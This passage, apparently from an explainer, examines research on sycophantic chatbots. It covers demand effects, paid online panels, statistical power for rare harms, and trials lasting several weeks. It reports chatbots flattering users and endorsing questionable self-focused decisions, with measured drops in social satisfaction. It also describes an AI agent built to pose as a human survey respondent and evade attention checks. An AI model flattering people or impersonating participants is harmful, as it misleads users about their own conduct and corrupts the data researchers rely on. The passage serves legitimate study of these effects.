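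These ranges leave out sampling error, so the real uncertainty is larger. Weak demand wouldn't fully account for any of the results, but strong demand could fully account for the two smallest. The average may also be too low for quarrels, because the largest responses to the weak wording, between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, came from tasks where people decided how to treat somebody else, such as how much to return to a player who had trusted them. An allowance of 0.3 would cover the whole live effect on willingness to repair.

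Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, got more reassuring results. In five surveys with over 12,000 people, they repeated published political science experiments and told a random subset of participants the hypothesis. One experiment tested whether people prefer news from an outlet that favours their party. Another tested whether Americans are less willing to use force against a country developing nuclear weapons if it is a democracy.

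Participants who heard the hypothesis were more likely to identify it later, but the experimental effects didn't grow. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the bonus added 14 percentage points to the effect of describing the country as a democracy. In the samples from a survey company, the bonus made no detectable difference.

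Some participants who were not told the hypothesis might have worked it out themselves, which would distort that group's results too. In that group, 33 per cent picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Those who guessed right in one experiment showed an effect about 6 percentage points larger in the next, though this difference could easily be chance. If it were real and entirely due to demand, it would raise an average effect from about 18 points to 21.

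Other tests had similar results. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, telling Prolific participants the hypothesis changed what they believed about the study but not their answers, including those about a moral dilemma in a vignette. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* examines the case of an ill-intentioned researcher who makes strong requests in opposite directions to the two groups being compared. These requests never eliminated or reversed a real difference, but in larger online samples they sometimes produced a difference where there should have been almost none. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough.

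### Whether these results carry over to a conversation

None of these tests had participants converse with a chatbot. Mummolo and Peterson expected online surveys to be less prone to demand effects partly because nobody interacts with the participants, and because the treatment is often a few words buried among other questions. In a live-chat study, the treatment is a conversation about the participant's own life that can last eight rounds.

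Inattention may also explain some of the null results. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants couldn't identify a hypothesis they had read minutes earlier. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) raises the possibility that demand effects look harmless only because participants aren't reading closely. In de Quidt and colleagues' representative sample, about 65 per cent failed an attention check, and those who passed responded more to the requests. Someone typing messages about her own quarrel has to pay attention, so she is more likely to take in both the chatbot's arguments and the cues.

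The tests, however, told participants the hypothesis, which a sycophantic chatbot never does. Nora has to guess what the researchers expect, and she could be wrong. She might decide the study is about whether AI gives good advice, and rate the chatbot highly without changing her view of the quarrel. She also has a real opinion about her friend, whereas people dividing a dollar with a stranger may have had no firm preference to give up. Demand probably doesn't account for the large effects on how right people feel, but the evidence is too indirect to rule it out for effects of about 0.2.

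### Beliefs about the chatbot

Participants' beliefs about AI can also affect their answers, even if they never think about the hypothesis. In Cheng and colleagues' study 2b, labelling the adviser as human or AI changed how trustworthy it seemed but did not significantly change how much its advice swayed people. So beliefs about a source may distort ratings of the chatbot more than judgements about the quarrel it advises on. This matters for claims that people trust or prefer sycophantic chatbots, because those claims rest on such ratings.

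Participants who already know that chatbots flatter might discount the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in chatbots' effects between people who named flattery or sycophancy as a drawback of AI tools and people who didn't. People who used AI at least weekly, however, moved further away from their initial leanings than less frequent users did (p = 0.02). Neither comparison shows what the beliefs or the experience caused, since people who worry about flattery or frequently use AI differ from others in many ways. Researchers could test the effect of the belief by warning a random half of participants that the chatbot tends to agree with its users, but the warning would itself be a strong cue to what the study is about.

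### Why paying for choices doesn't solve it

Participants should be less willing to please researchers when doing so costs them money, but the evidence for this is mixed. When de Quidt and colleagues randomly made some choices real and others hypothetical, people responded to the researchers' requests about equally, and if anything slightly more when the money was real. In the key-pressing task, though, the strongly worded request had about 3.5 times as much effect on people whose effort was unpaid. Among people earning 1 cent per 100 points, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that the wish to please had about the same effect as a 20 per cent rise in the rate. Stakes in these tasks were low, and larger sums might do more to discourage people from trying to please the researchers.

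Conlon and Schwardmann's paid choices deserve some trust for a different reason. The chatbot mostly argued for the side participants initially leaned towards, so those who wanted to please by going along with it would have moved further towards that side. With the ordinary chatbot, participants moved away from that side. Conlon and Schwardmann also report no evidence of *reactance*, which is pushing back because one feels pressured.

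Orne's point about repeated tests suggests another explanation for the narrower gap between the two groups. Participants may have taken a chat between their stated leaning and final choice as a hint that the choice should differ from the leaning. But the chat with the more sycophantic chatbot came at the same point and barely changed the gap. Politeness also can't explain why people made smaller errors on tasks with correct answers after using the ordinary chatbot.

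### Remedies and what they cost

**Cover stories** give participants a false or incomplete account of a study's purpose. Researchers could say that they are testing how easy a new chatbot is to use. This gives people a mundane explanation for the chatbot's agreement, though it can't hide the agreement itself. Cover stories also require deception, and they may only replace one guess about the purpose with another. If people come to expect lies, they also stop believing honest instructions. One of Orne's participants, who told him "Psychologists always lie!", had already reached that point.

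In debriefing, researchers ask participants what they think the study was about. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which participants hide their guesses to avoid spoiling their data, and researchers are happy not to press them. Dropping everyone who guessed correctly would also undo the random assignment if a sycophantic chatbot makes the purpose easier to guess. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this by grouping participants by their guesses about one experiment before giving them the treatment in the next.

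**Deliberate demand conditions** would replace the rough ranges above with measurements. After the chat, researchers would tell some people in each group that they expect participants to feel more in the right, and tell others that they expect participants to feel less in the right. Detecting a gap of 0.13 standard deviations would take about 930 people per message, more than the whole live-chat study had. De Quidt and colleagues tested a method that needs fewer people, in which the same people do a task normally and then repeat it with a request added. In that test, which used the strong wording, about 65 per cent changed their behaviour as asked, 30 per cent didn't change it and 5 per cent did the opposite. The responses were similar in size to those from separate groups.

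Researchers can use a delayed survey presented as unrelated to the chat. A week later, a participant might get a general questionnaire about her friendships, with one item about recent quarrels. She would have less reason to connect it with the chatbot. But some people won't come back, and hiding the connection raises problems of consent. The effect may also fade with time, so if it disappears, researchers won't know whether they removed demand effects or waited too long.

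Researchers come closest to preventing participants from guessing a study's purpose when they measure outcomes that participants don't know are measured. They could offer everyone a page of advice on how to apologise and record who opens it, or score letters to the other person in a conflict for admissions of fault, as Cheng and colleagues did with imagined conflicts. Participants know that somebody may read the letter, but not which feature of it counts. Such measures tend to be noisy, because a participant might open the page out of curiosity or skip it because they already know what to say. Recording private behaviour without telling people also needs a stronger ethical justification than asking them to tick a box.

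## Who takes part: paid online panels

Many of the researchers mentioned so far recruited their participants through the *participant platform* Prolific, so much of the evidence on sycophancy is about people who volunteer for paid studies.

### How a study fills its places

A researcher posts a study on Prolific with its length and pay, and Prolific offers it to members who are eligible based on details they have provided, such as their date of birth and ethnicity. Members then decide whether to take part. In the live-chat study on quarrels, participants received $4 for a survey of about 20 minutes, and people without a matching conflict received a smaller sum, at a rate of $12 an hour.

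Researchers can also ask for a "representative" sample of the United Kingdom or the United States. For the standard version, Prolific combines five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups into 50 subgroups and uses census figures to set the number of places for each. A subgroup that makes up 2 per cent of the population gets 16 places in a study of 800, and those places go to members of the subgroup who choose to take part.

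This is quota sampling. The Government Analysis Function's *Quota sampling guidance* (2018), written for British officials, classes it as a non-probability method because nobody knows a given person's chance of selection. Nora would have a known chance of being picked in a random draw from all American adults, but a quota sample can include her only if she has joined Prolific, and her chance then depends on how often she looks for studies. Someone who takes several studies a day is much more likely to appear in any given study than someone in the same subgroup who takes one a month.

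Conlon and Schwardmann recruited their sample to match American adults on gender, race and age, with these results:

| | Sample (1,510 people) | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.5% | 51.0% |
| Non-Hispanic White | 61.6% | 59.9% |
| Mean age | 42.7 | 48.2 |
| Four-year college degree | 58.7% | 33.6% |

The sample closely matches the population on gender and race. It is five and a half years younger on average, which can happen even with age quotas if most people in the oldest bracket are near its minimum age. There was no quota for education, and the share of graduates is far too high.

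The surplus of graduates skews the average effect only if sycophancy affects graduates differently from other people. If the effect were 0.1 standard deviations among graduates and 0.3 among everyone else, the average would be 0.18 in this sample (0.587 × 0.1 + 0.413 × 0.3) and 0.23 in the population. Even a threefold difference would therefore change the average only modestly, and researchers could correct for it by giving non-graduates more weight. They can't do the same for traits they didn't measure or for groups missing from the sample.

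### What panels do well

Paid online panels let researchers collect data quickly. In *Tap into representative samples, free of charge*, Prolific advertises more than 200,000 identity-checked members and data sets within two hours. Conlon and Schwardmann collected about 10,000 conversations in ten days. A psychologist recruiting undergraduates instead would have had trouble finding 1,510, and nearly all would have been about twenty years old.

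Panel members also answer many questions similarly to the wider population. In one comparison with a national survey of Americans, Prolific samples were generally representative in their experiences and beliefs about online privacy and security, but differed greatly in technical knowledge and social media use. Another comparison suggested that Prolific data may misestimate some attitudes to AI.

These comparisons are of average answers, but an experiment measures a difference between groups. Prolific members might be less sure of themselves than other Americans but respond just as strongly to flattery, and the experiment would then still estimate the effect correctly. Unusual attitudes to AI among Prolific members are more worrying, because they could plausibly change how much a chatbot's approval affects them.

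### Answers that no participant wrote

People were cheating on paid surveys before chatbots could help them. Many of the responses that looked automated came from people abroad who knew little English and wanted the money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Language models have made it easier to cheat well. A participant can have a chatbot write some of her answers, or have an *agent*, a program that operates a web browser by itself, take the whole survey.

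The first kind of cheating is fairly common. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific members surveyed admitted using language models in some of their survey work, though fewer than a tenth did so very frequently. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 per cent of its Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Copying a question doesn't prove that someone took it to a chatbot, but one answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

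AI agents that can complete a whole survey are a newer worry. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one from a commercial language model and a prompt of about 500 words. The agent answered as an invented person with a set age, income and education, kept a record of its earlier answers, and typed letter by letter with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It got 30 per cent of state capitals right when the invented person had little schooling, and 95.5 per cent when that person had a postgraduate degree.

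Westwood showed what an agent can do. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to count how many agents are taking surveys. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several agents, and kept the five tests that nearly all the people passed and many agents failed. One measured typing patterns, and others hid instructions in text that only a machine would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five. The rate was 6.0 per cent on Prolific, 19.6 per cent on a panel from the survey company Qualtrics, and 41.0 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

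The Prolific figure comes from 200 people, so the true rate could be from about 3.5 to 10 per cent, and it isn't significantly different from the in-person rate. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text rather than agents. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that undetected agents are unlikely to be common, but warn that their tests may miss people who get a chatbot's help with some answers.

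Some of the other reassuring evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. A study reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) also found little sign of infiltration, but two of its authors work for Prolific. One of them, Andrew Gordon, said he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. He is also among the critics in Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), who accuse Westwood of overstating the danger by conflating distinct risks.

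Platforms try to keep agents out at enrolment. Prolific checks identity documents, and Zhang and colleagues judged that enrolment procedures on platforms with low failure rates seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. An identity check can confirm that a real person opened the account, but not that the same person wrote the answers. Researchers can add defences such as blocking paste or asking for spoken replies, although Rilla and colleagues expect many of these to fail as agents improve. The attention check that removed 32 people from the live-chat study would probably not have stopped an agent like Westwood's.

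### What this would do to a chat experiment

If a fraction f of the participants are agents, then

measured gap = (1 − f) × gap among people + f × gap among agents.

The live-chat gap in willingness to repair was 0.49 points. If f is 6 per cent, the failure rate on Prolific, and agents gave the same ratings whichever chatbot they had talked to, they would dilute the result, and the gap among people would be 0.52. But Westwood found that his agent could work out a researcher's hypothesis and produce answers that confirmed it. If agents rated their willingness to repair at 2 after a sycophantic chat and 6 after a disapproving one, they would add 0.24 points to the gap, and the gap among people would be only 0.27. The same 4-point difference in agents' ratings would reduce the larger effect, on feeling in the right, from 1.04 to 0.85 among people.

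That is close to a worst case, because it treats everyone who failed a test as an agent giving the answers the researcher wants. Still, a small share of agents could account for nearly half of the smaller effect. The distortion would be much larger in studies on platforms that screen participants less carefully.

A live-chat study has a further problem, since an agent has no real quarrel with a friend to discuss. It would make one up, and two language models would then discuss something that never happened. Participants who use a chatbot for only part of the study cause a different problem. If Nora has ChatGPT write the letter to her friend but fills in the ratings herself, her ratings are still her own, but the letter shows how ChatGPT apologises. Chatbots tend to write politely, so this could make letters from the two groups look more alike than if participants had written them themselves.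 The researchers who ran the vignette studies disabled copying and pasting, which makes this less likely in those studies.

Rilla and colleagues also expect people to behave differently when they suspect AI is involved, even if it isn't. This could affect studies that label a reply as human. Participants who doubt the label would respond the same way whether a reply was labeled human or AI, and the researchers might conclude that the source doesn't matter. In study 2b, people rated the supposed human as more trustworthy, so at least some believed the label.

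### Who is missing, and what being paid changes

Prolific admits only adults, but nearly a third of American teenagers report having "serious conversations" with AI instead of people, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite. Their own participants were fluent in English, lived in the United States and had a mean age of 38. The researchers acknowledge that the results probably reflect American social norms and may not hold elsewhere. In a culture where people apologise to keep the peace regardless of who was at fault, a chatbot's verdict might have less influence on whether they apologise.

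People in a crisis are unlikely to fill in surveys for a few dollars. People who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot, one sold as a friend or partner, might well join a panel, but the quotas don't ensure that they appear in proportion to their share of the population. If they made up 1 per cent of the population, a proportional sample of 800 would include only eight of them.

Many participants in paid online panels are practised at taking surveys. In the survey reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, 40 per cent of respondents had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. People who take surveys this often may answer quickly and recognise the purpose of a question. They might also have used several other researchers' chatbots that week.

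Payment also changes the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann promised participants extra money if their chats scored in the top half for being "engaged and on-topic." An ordinary user can skim a reply for the sentence that supports her view. If the bonus made people read more carefully, they may have taken in more of the chatbot's counterarguments, which would help explain why their choices moved away from their initial leanings.

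The screening could have worked in the other direction. Conlon and Schwardmann excluded 13.6 per cent of people at the start for getting too many attention and comprehension questions wrong. The ordinary chatbot seemed to help most when someone had misunderstood a task, so the excluded people might have gained more from it than those who stayed, or they might have ignored it as they had ignored the instructions.

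### People who go looking for agreement

Random assignment makes the groups in a study similar to each other, but the participants may still differ from people who choose on their own to talk to a chatbot about their quarrels.

Suppose that 10 people in 100 seek validation after a quarrel, and that a sycophantic chatbot raises their certainty by 0.8 points and everyone else's by 0.1. A perfectly run experiment on all 100 would find an average effect of 0.17 points (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.1). But in ordinary use, the validation-seekers might account for 60 of every 100 conversations about quarrels, which would make the average effect per conversation 0.52 points. The experiment's result would be accurate for its sample but would understate the effect in ordinary use by a factor of about three.

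Studies that use paid panels could also overstate the effect, because people who look for support may already be so sure of themselves that a chatbot can't change their minds much. If Nora would have rated herself 7 out of 7 before opening the app, affirmation can't raise the rating, though it might still discourage her from apologising.

Conlon and Schwardmann looked for self-selection of this kind. After explaining a task, they asked participants whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later task, and honoured the choice for a random 1 per cent. Participants asked for the chatbot more often in tasks where they later found it useful and enjoyable, but not more often in tasks where it pushed opinions apart.

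This is better evidence than most studies offer, but it concerns a narrow choice. The number of conversations was fixed, so participants chose which task to discuss, not whether to consult a chatbot. Wanting help with a tax calculation is also different from wanting to hear that a friend was unreasonable. To test the idea on quarrels, researchers could ask participants beforehand whether they would normally discuss a particular quarrel with a chatbot, then randomly assign everyone to a chatbot regardless of their answers. They could then compare the effect between those who said yes and those who said no.

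### Can almost anyone be susceptible?

Cheng and colleagues write that "almost anyone can be susceptible" to sycophantic AI, not only people who were already vulnerable. They base this partly on tests for *moderators*, traits that make an effect larger or smaller. Few of the traits they tested, which included age, gender, personality and attitudes to AI, made a significant difference.

Ordinary adults took part in the study and the average effect was clear, so vulnerable people can't be the only ones affected. But an average increase of one point in how strongly participants felt they were in the right could mean that everyone moved by one point, or that a third moved by three points and the rest didn't move. Finding few moderators doesn't show which of these happened, because a study large enough to detect an average effect is usually too small to detect differences between subgroups.

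A difference in effect between two subgroups is harder to detect than an average effect of the same size, because each subgroup contains fewer people and the comparison combines the uncertainty of both. With N participants split evenly between two chatbots, the standard error of the average effect, in standard deviations, is 2/√N. The standard error is 2/√(N/2) for the effect within half the sample and 4/√N for the difference between the effects in the two halves, which is twice the standard error of the average effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, researchers need four times as many people to detect a difference between the halves as to detect an average effect of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, they need sixteen times as many.

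For a study of 800 people, this gives:

| Comparison | Standard error | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic and disapproving groups | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Effect in one half of the sample and in the other | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Effect among 80 people and among the other 720 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The effect on willingness to repair in the live study was about 0.26. If it had been 0.39 in one half of the sample and 0.13 in the other, the study would have had about a 45 per cent chance of detecting this threefold difference. The actual chance would have been lower, because Cheng and colleagues tested about twenty traits and rightly required stronger evidence for each to avoid false positives.

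In study 2a, sycophancy lowered willingness to repair by an extra 0.21 points for each additional point on a scale of favourable attitudes to AI (p = 0.005). In the live chat, which had different participants, the extra drop was 0.20 points (p = 0.015). Neither result survived the correction for multiple tests, so both count as nulls. The two estimates are almost the same, but attitude to AI was one of twenty traits, and picking it out afterwards makes the similarity look more impressive than it is. A new study should test this trait alone. If the effect is real, someone whose attitude to AI is two points more favourable than average would show nearly double the average live effect, and people who are keen on AI are presumably more likely to ask it about their quarrels.

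Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest the opposite, since regular AI users in their study moved further from their initial leanings than other participants did. The two studies used very different tasks, so both findings could be correct.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison with vulnerable people also requires measuring vulnerability. Personality and demographics are poor indicators of who is isolated, delusional or suicidal. Even if a sample had included such people and researchers had asked about these conditions, the group would probably have been too small to reveal anything but a very large difference.

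### Harms too rare to appear

Suppose that none of the 800 people in a live-chat study comes to serious harm. If the true rate of such harm is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰, which drops below 5 per cent only when p is above 0.37 per cent. So the study is compatible with any rate up to about 0.4 per cent. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the *rule of three*, which puts it at about 3/n when there are no cases among n people, or 3/800 here.

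Only half of those 800 people would have talked to the sycophantic chatbot, however. The limit for them is 3/400, or 0.75 per cent.

Even such low rates could mean harm to many people, because ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to figures that Conlon and Schwardmann cite. If 1 in 10,000 of them came to serious harm, 90,000 people would be affected, but a study of 800 people would have a 92 per cent chance of including no cases. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, researchers would need to find no cases among 30,000 people using the sycophantic chatbot.

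The calculation assumes that someone would notice the harm. A survey that ends a few minutes after the chat would miss nearly anything serious.

If a harm also happens to people who don't use chatbots, researchers have to show that it is more common in one group than in another. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, for instance, 6 to 8 per cent of people got noticeably worse on tests for depression or anxiety. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 7 to 8 per cent, a study would need about 11,000 people in each group.

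A larger panel would help with these numbers but wouldn't change the kind of people who take part. If 30,000 Prolific members used a sycophantic chatbot without serious harm, the limit of 1 in 10,000 would apply to people like them. It would be weak evidence about the risk to people in the middle of a psychotic episode, who are unlikely to be taking surveys but are among the severe cases researchers have found in chat logs.

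## From one session to several weeks

Most of the experiments described so far measured people within minutes of a single chat, but Nora might talk to her chatbot several times a week for years.

### What one session leaves open

Suppose each session shifts one of Nora's attitudes by an amount e, and a share r of the shift she has built up survives until the next session. Her total shift is e after the first session, e + re after the second and e + re + r²e after the third. After n sessions it is

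total shift = e(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

A one-session experiment estimates e but gives no information about r. The table shows, in multiples of e, how much r matters for someone who has four sessions a week for three weeks and then stops.

| Share surviving to the next session (r) | After 1 session | After 4 | After 8 | After 12 | Three weeks after the last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
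| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 3.44 | 5.70 | 7.18 | 2.03 |
| 1 (nothing fades) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 |

A study of 800 people would probably miss a single-session effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Suppose each session adds an effect of that size. After 12 sessions, the total would be only 0.06 if 20% of the accumulated effect carried over from each session to the next, but 0.36 if 90% did.

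An attitude can only build up if the sessions keep affecting it. Nora's opinion about the birthday dinner won't build up over 12 chats if only one is about the dinner and the rest are about her job and sleep. A more general attitude, such as how much she values her friends' advice, might build up.

The formula also assumes that e and r never change, which can't be right for large effects. If each chat about a quarrel had the 1.04-point effect of Cheng and colleagues' live chat and r were 0.9, 12 chats would produce a difference of about 7.5 points on a scale that spans only 6 points.

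Habituation could limit the build-up, since the tenth compliment may do less than the first. If each session's effect is h times the previous one's, the total after n sessions is e(rⁿ − hⁿ)/(r − h). With r at 0.9 and h at 0.8, the total peaks at 2.7e after six sessions and falls to 2.1e by the twelfth, although Nora is still using the chatbot.

Friends and family can also limit the shift. If Nora's sister tells her between sessions that she was unfair, less of the shift remains. Halving r from 0.9 to 0.45 cuts the total after 12 sessions from 7.2e to 1.8e. But if the chatbot makes her less inclined to talk to her sister, r will rise and the shift will build up faster. Researchers can't tell from a single session which of these happens.

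### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the three-week trial after three shorter studies. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important various kinds of support would be from either an AI or someone close to them. They wanted much more emotional support (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) from people than from an AI, but practical information about equally from both.

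Studies 2 and 3 were the single-chat comparisons with a neutral chatbot described earlier. In study 2, people felt more supported by the sycophantic chatbot and were more certain about what to do next after using it (d = 0.39), but they didn't find it significantly more informative. In study 3, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to have to work harder to make someone close understand them, and slightly more so when that person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

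Study 4 tested whether such effects appear over weeks of use. The analysis covers 1,364 participants, each assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each, four a week. They chose their topics from 16 prompts about subjects such as relationships, careers and habits. The no-chatbot group completed only the first and last surveys.

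The main comparisons are between the sycophantic chatbot and the neutral one:

| Outcome | Difference (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between wanting advice from close people and from the chatbot | 0.19 (narrower) | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 (lower) | 0.022 |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | 0.719 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
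| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | 0.080 |

Participants in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask their chatbot for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. Their average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both averages are well above the midpoint, so the typical participant in either group was fairly happy with their social life.

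The researchers preregistered the satisfaction measure only as exploratory, so this finding needs to be replicated in a study with satisfaction as a main outcome.

The null results are evidence against large effects but don't rule out small ones. With roughly 340 people in each group, the margin of error is up to about 0.15, so the result for feeling understood by other people is compatible with a drop of 0.20, as large as the drop in satisfaction. The estimate for intellectual humility is so close to zero that a drop of that size is unlikely.

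It is also unclear which chatbot caused the difference in satisfaction. The main text compares satisfaction between the sycophantic and neutral groups and gives no figure for people without a chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people less satisfied with their friends, as the article's title implies, or the neutral one, which laid out several perspectives on people's problems, may have helped them get on better with others. A weekly survey of the no-chatbot group could have settled this.

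Ibrahim and colleagues propose a mechanism for the drop in satisfaction. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by their chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. In a statistical model, this narrower gap accounted for 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers conclude that the sycophantic chatbot made human company seem worse by comparison.

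That could be true, but part of the relationship may be an artifact of the measures. Someone who feels misunderstood by her friends will have a narrow gap and be dissatisfied with her social life, whatever chatbot she uses. The finding that feeling understood by the chatbot did not by itself explain the drop fits this explanation as well as the paper's. Researchers cannot randomly assign the size of the gap, as they can the chatbot.

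### Whether the effects grew

Of the measures taken after each session, only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot grew, and it also grew in the neutral group, though more slowly and from a lower start. The article's wording nevertheless suggests an accelerating change. Its title says that sycophantic AI makes human interaction less satisfying "over time", and its abstract says that users "became" nearly as likely to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

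The shift in advice-seeking "emerged early and persisted", according to Ibrahim and colleagues, who first measured it at the end of the first week, after about four sessions. If each session added the same effect, e, and 90% of the accumulated shift carried over to the next session (r = 0.9), the shift would have roughly doubled by the end of the trial, from 3.44e to 7.18e. A shift that appears early and then holds steady suggests that the effect did not accumulate in this way.

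Most of each session's effect might fade within a day or two, until the next session renews it. Or the first few conversations might change people's attitudes permanently, with later ones adding nothing. Both would produce the same flat line over three weeks of regular use. Once people stopped, the shift would disappear within days in the first case but remain in the second. The main text reports no measurement after the last session, so readers can't use it to tell the two apart.

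For social satisfaction, the main text reports a difference in level over the three weeks but doesn't report that it widened. "Over time" is accurate if it means "during three weeks of use", but misleading if readers take it to mean that people became less and less satisfied.

The discussion goes further, claiming that sycophancy can have "lasting effects even on the median user". The study had no follow-up, so it shows effects only while people were still talking to the chatbot. The claim about the median user rests partly on tests that found no larger effects among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. A trial of this size could easily miss such differences, as with the moderators in the live-chat study.

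Comparing studies 3 and 4 can't fill the gap either, because their main results concerned different outcomes. Study 3 measured how much effort people expected a conversation to take, while study 4 measured where they wanted to get advice and how satisfied they were. If researchers had asked the same question after one session and after 12, the ratio of the two effects would have given a rough estimate of r.

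### How close the trial came to ordinary use

Ibrahim and colleagues chose the 16 prompts so that validation could do harm. Each was about a questionable decision, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. This is a sensible way to look for an effect, because a chatbot that approves of a good decision does no harm. They also found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was less considerate of others and more self-focused than the other chatbots' advice, and that people who received it reported stronger intentions to follow it. But Nora's real conversations would include recipes and spreadsheets, so 12 sessions in the trial may contain as many risky moments as several months of ordinary use.

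The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. Many commercial chatbots now remember their users, and this may make them more sycophantic, according to *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department. A chatbot that remembered Nora's complaints about her friend could also bring them up the following week. The trial may therefore understate the effect of products with memory, although a longer trial described below found that memory made little difference to most outcomes.

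All the participants used the same version of GPT-4o from 2024, and a newer model might flatter people less clumsily.

Every outcome was self-reported, including time spent with others. Participants could also earn a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions, so the schedule fixed how much they used the chatbot. In ordinary life, people can stop using a chatbot if they tire of its flattery or return five times a day if they enjoy it. Fixing usage makes the groups comparable, but it prevents people who like being affirmed from seeking out more affirmation, which is one of the main ways a small effect might grow.

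In study 5, people preferred the sycophantic chatbot. Those who picked it mostly said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, not that its advice was the most useful. They chose after three exchanges with each chatbot, so their choice is evidence about first impressions.

In the chatbot groups, 15.7 per cent of people failed to complete all 12 sessions, and 10 per cent of the control group failed to complete both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in attrition between conditions (p = 0.36). Their test statistic, 2.05, produces that p-value only if the test covered three groups, so it probably compared the three chatbots and left out the control group.

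The researchers kept people with missing answers in the analysis by using a method that assumes their recorded answers are a fair guide to the missing ones. That assumption would fail if, for example, people left because the chatbot had begun to annoy them. But attrition is unlikely to explain the whole satisfaction result. The 0.19-point gap would disappear only if people who left the sycophantic group had been about 1.2 points more satisfied than those who stayed, with no such difference in the neutral group.

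### Longer trials of other features

Two trials lasted a week longer but didn't set out to vary sycophancy. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. They varied whether people typed or talked to the chatbot, and whether the conversations were personal. The outcomes included loneliness, time with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

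The assigned conditions had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but their level of use was not randomly assigned. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Any study that compared Nora with someone who rarely asks a chatbot for advice would have the same difficulty separating cause from effect.

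*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship with its user. The study used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The chatbot's behaviour ranged from cold and formal to joking, claiming to have feelings and taking a personal interest in the user. Steering is harder for users to override than written instructions, which is useful when people talk to the same chatbot for a month.

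Steering the model from cold to warm also raised its sycophancy score on a standard test from 36.9 per cent to 88.6 per cent, over a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. The trial is therefore indirect evidence about sycophancy, because the steering also changed the model's warmth, humour and claims to have feelings.

The researchers enrolled 2,028 British adults, who had a 5-to-10-minute conversation with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and gave half of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91 per cent stayed to the end.

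| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 weeks, 12 sessions | 4 weeks | 4 weeks, 20 daily sessions |
| What they varied | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | Text or voice, and type of conversation | Relationship-seeking, topic and memory |
| Effect of the assigned chatbot on general well-being | None detected | None detected on loneliness | None detected |
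| What did change | Advice-seeking and social satisfaction | Nothing significant | Attachment and wish for AI companionship |

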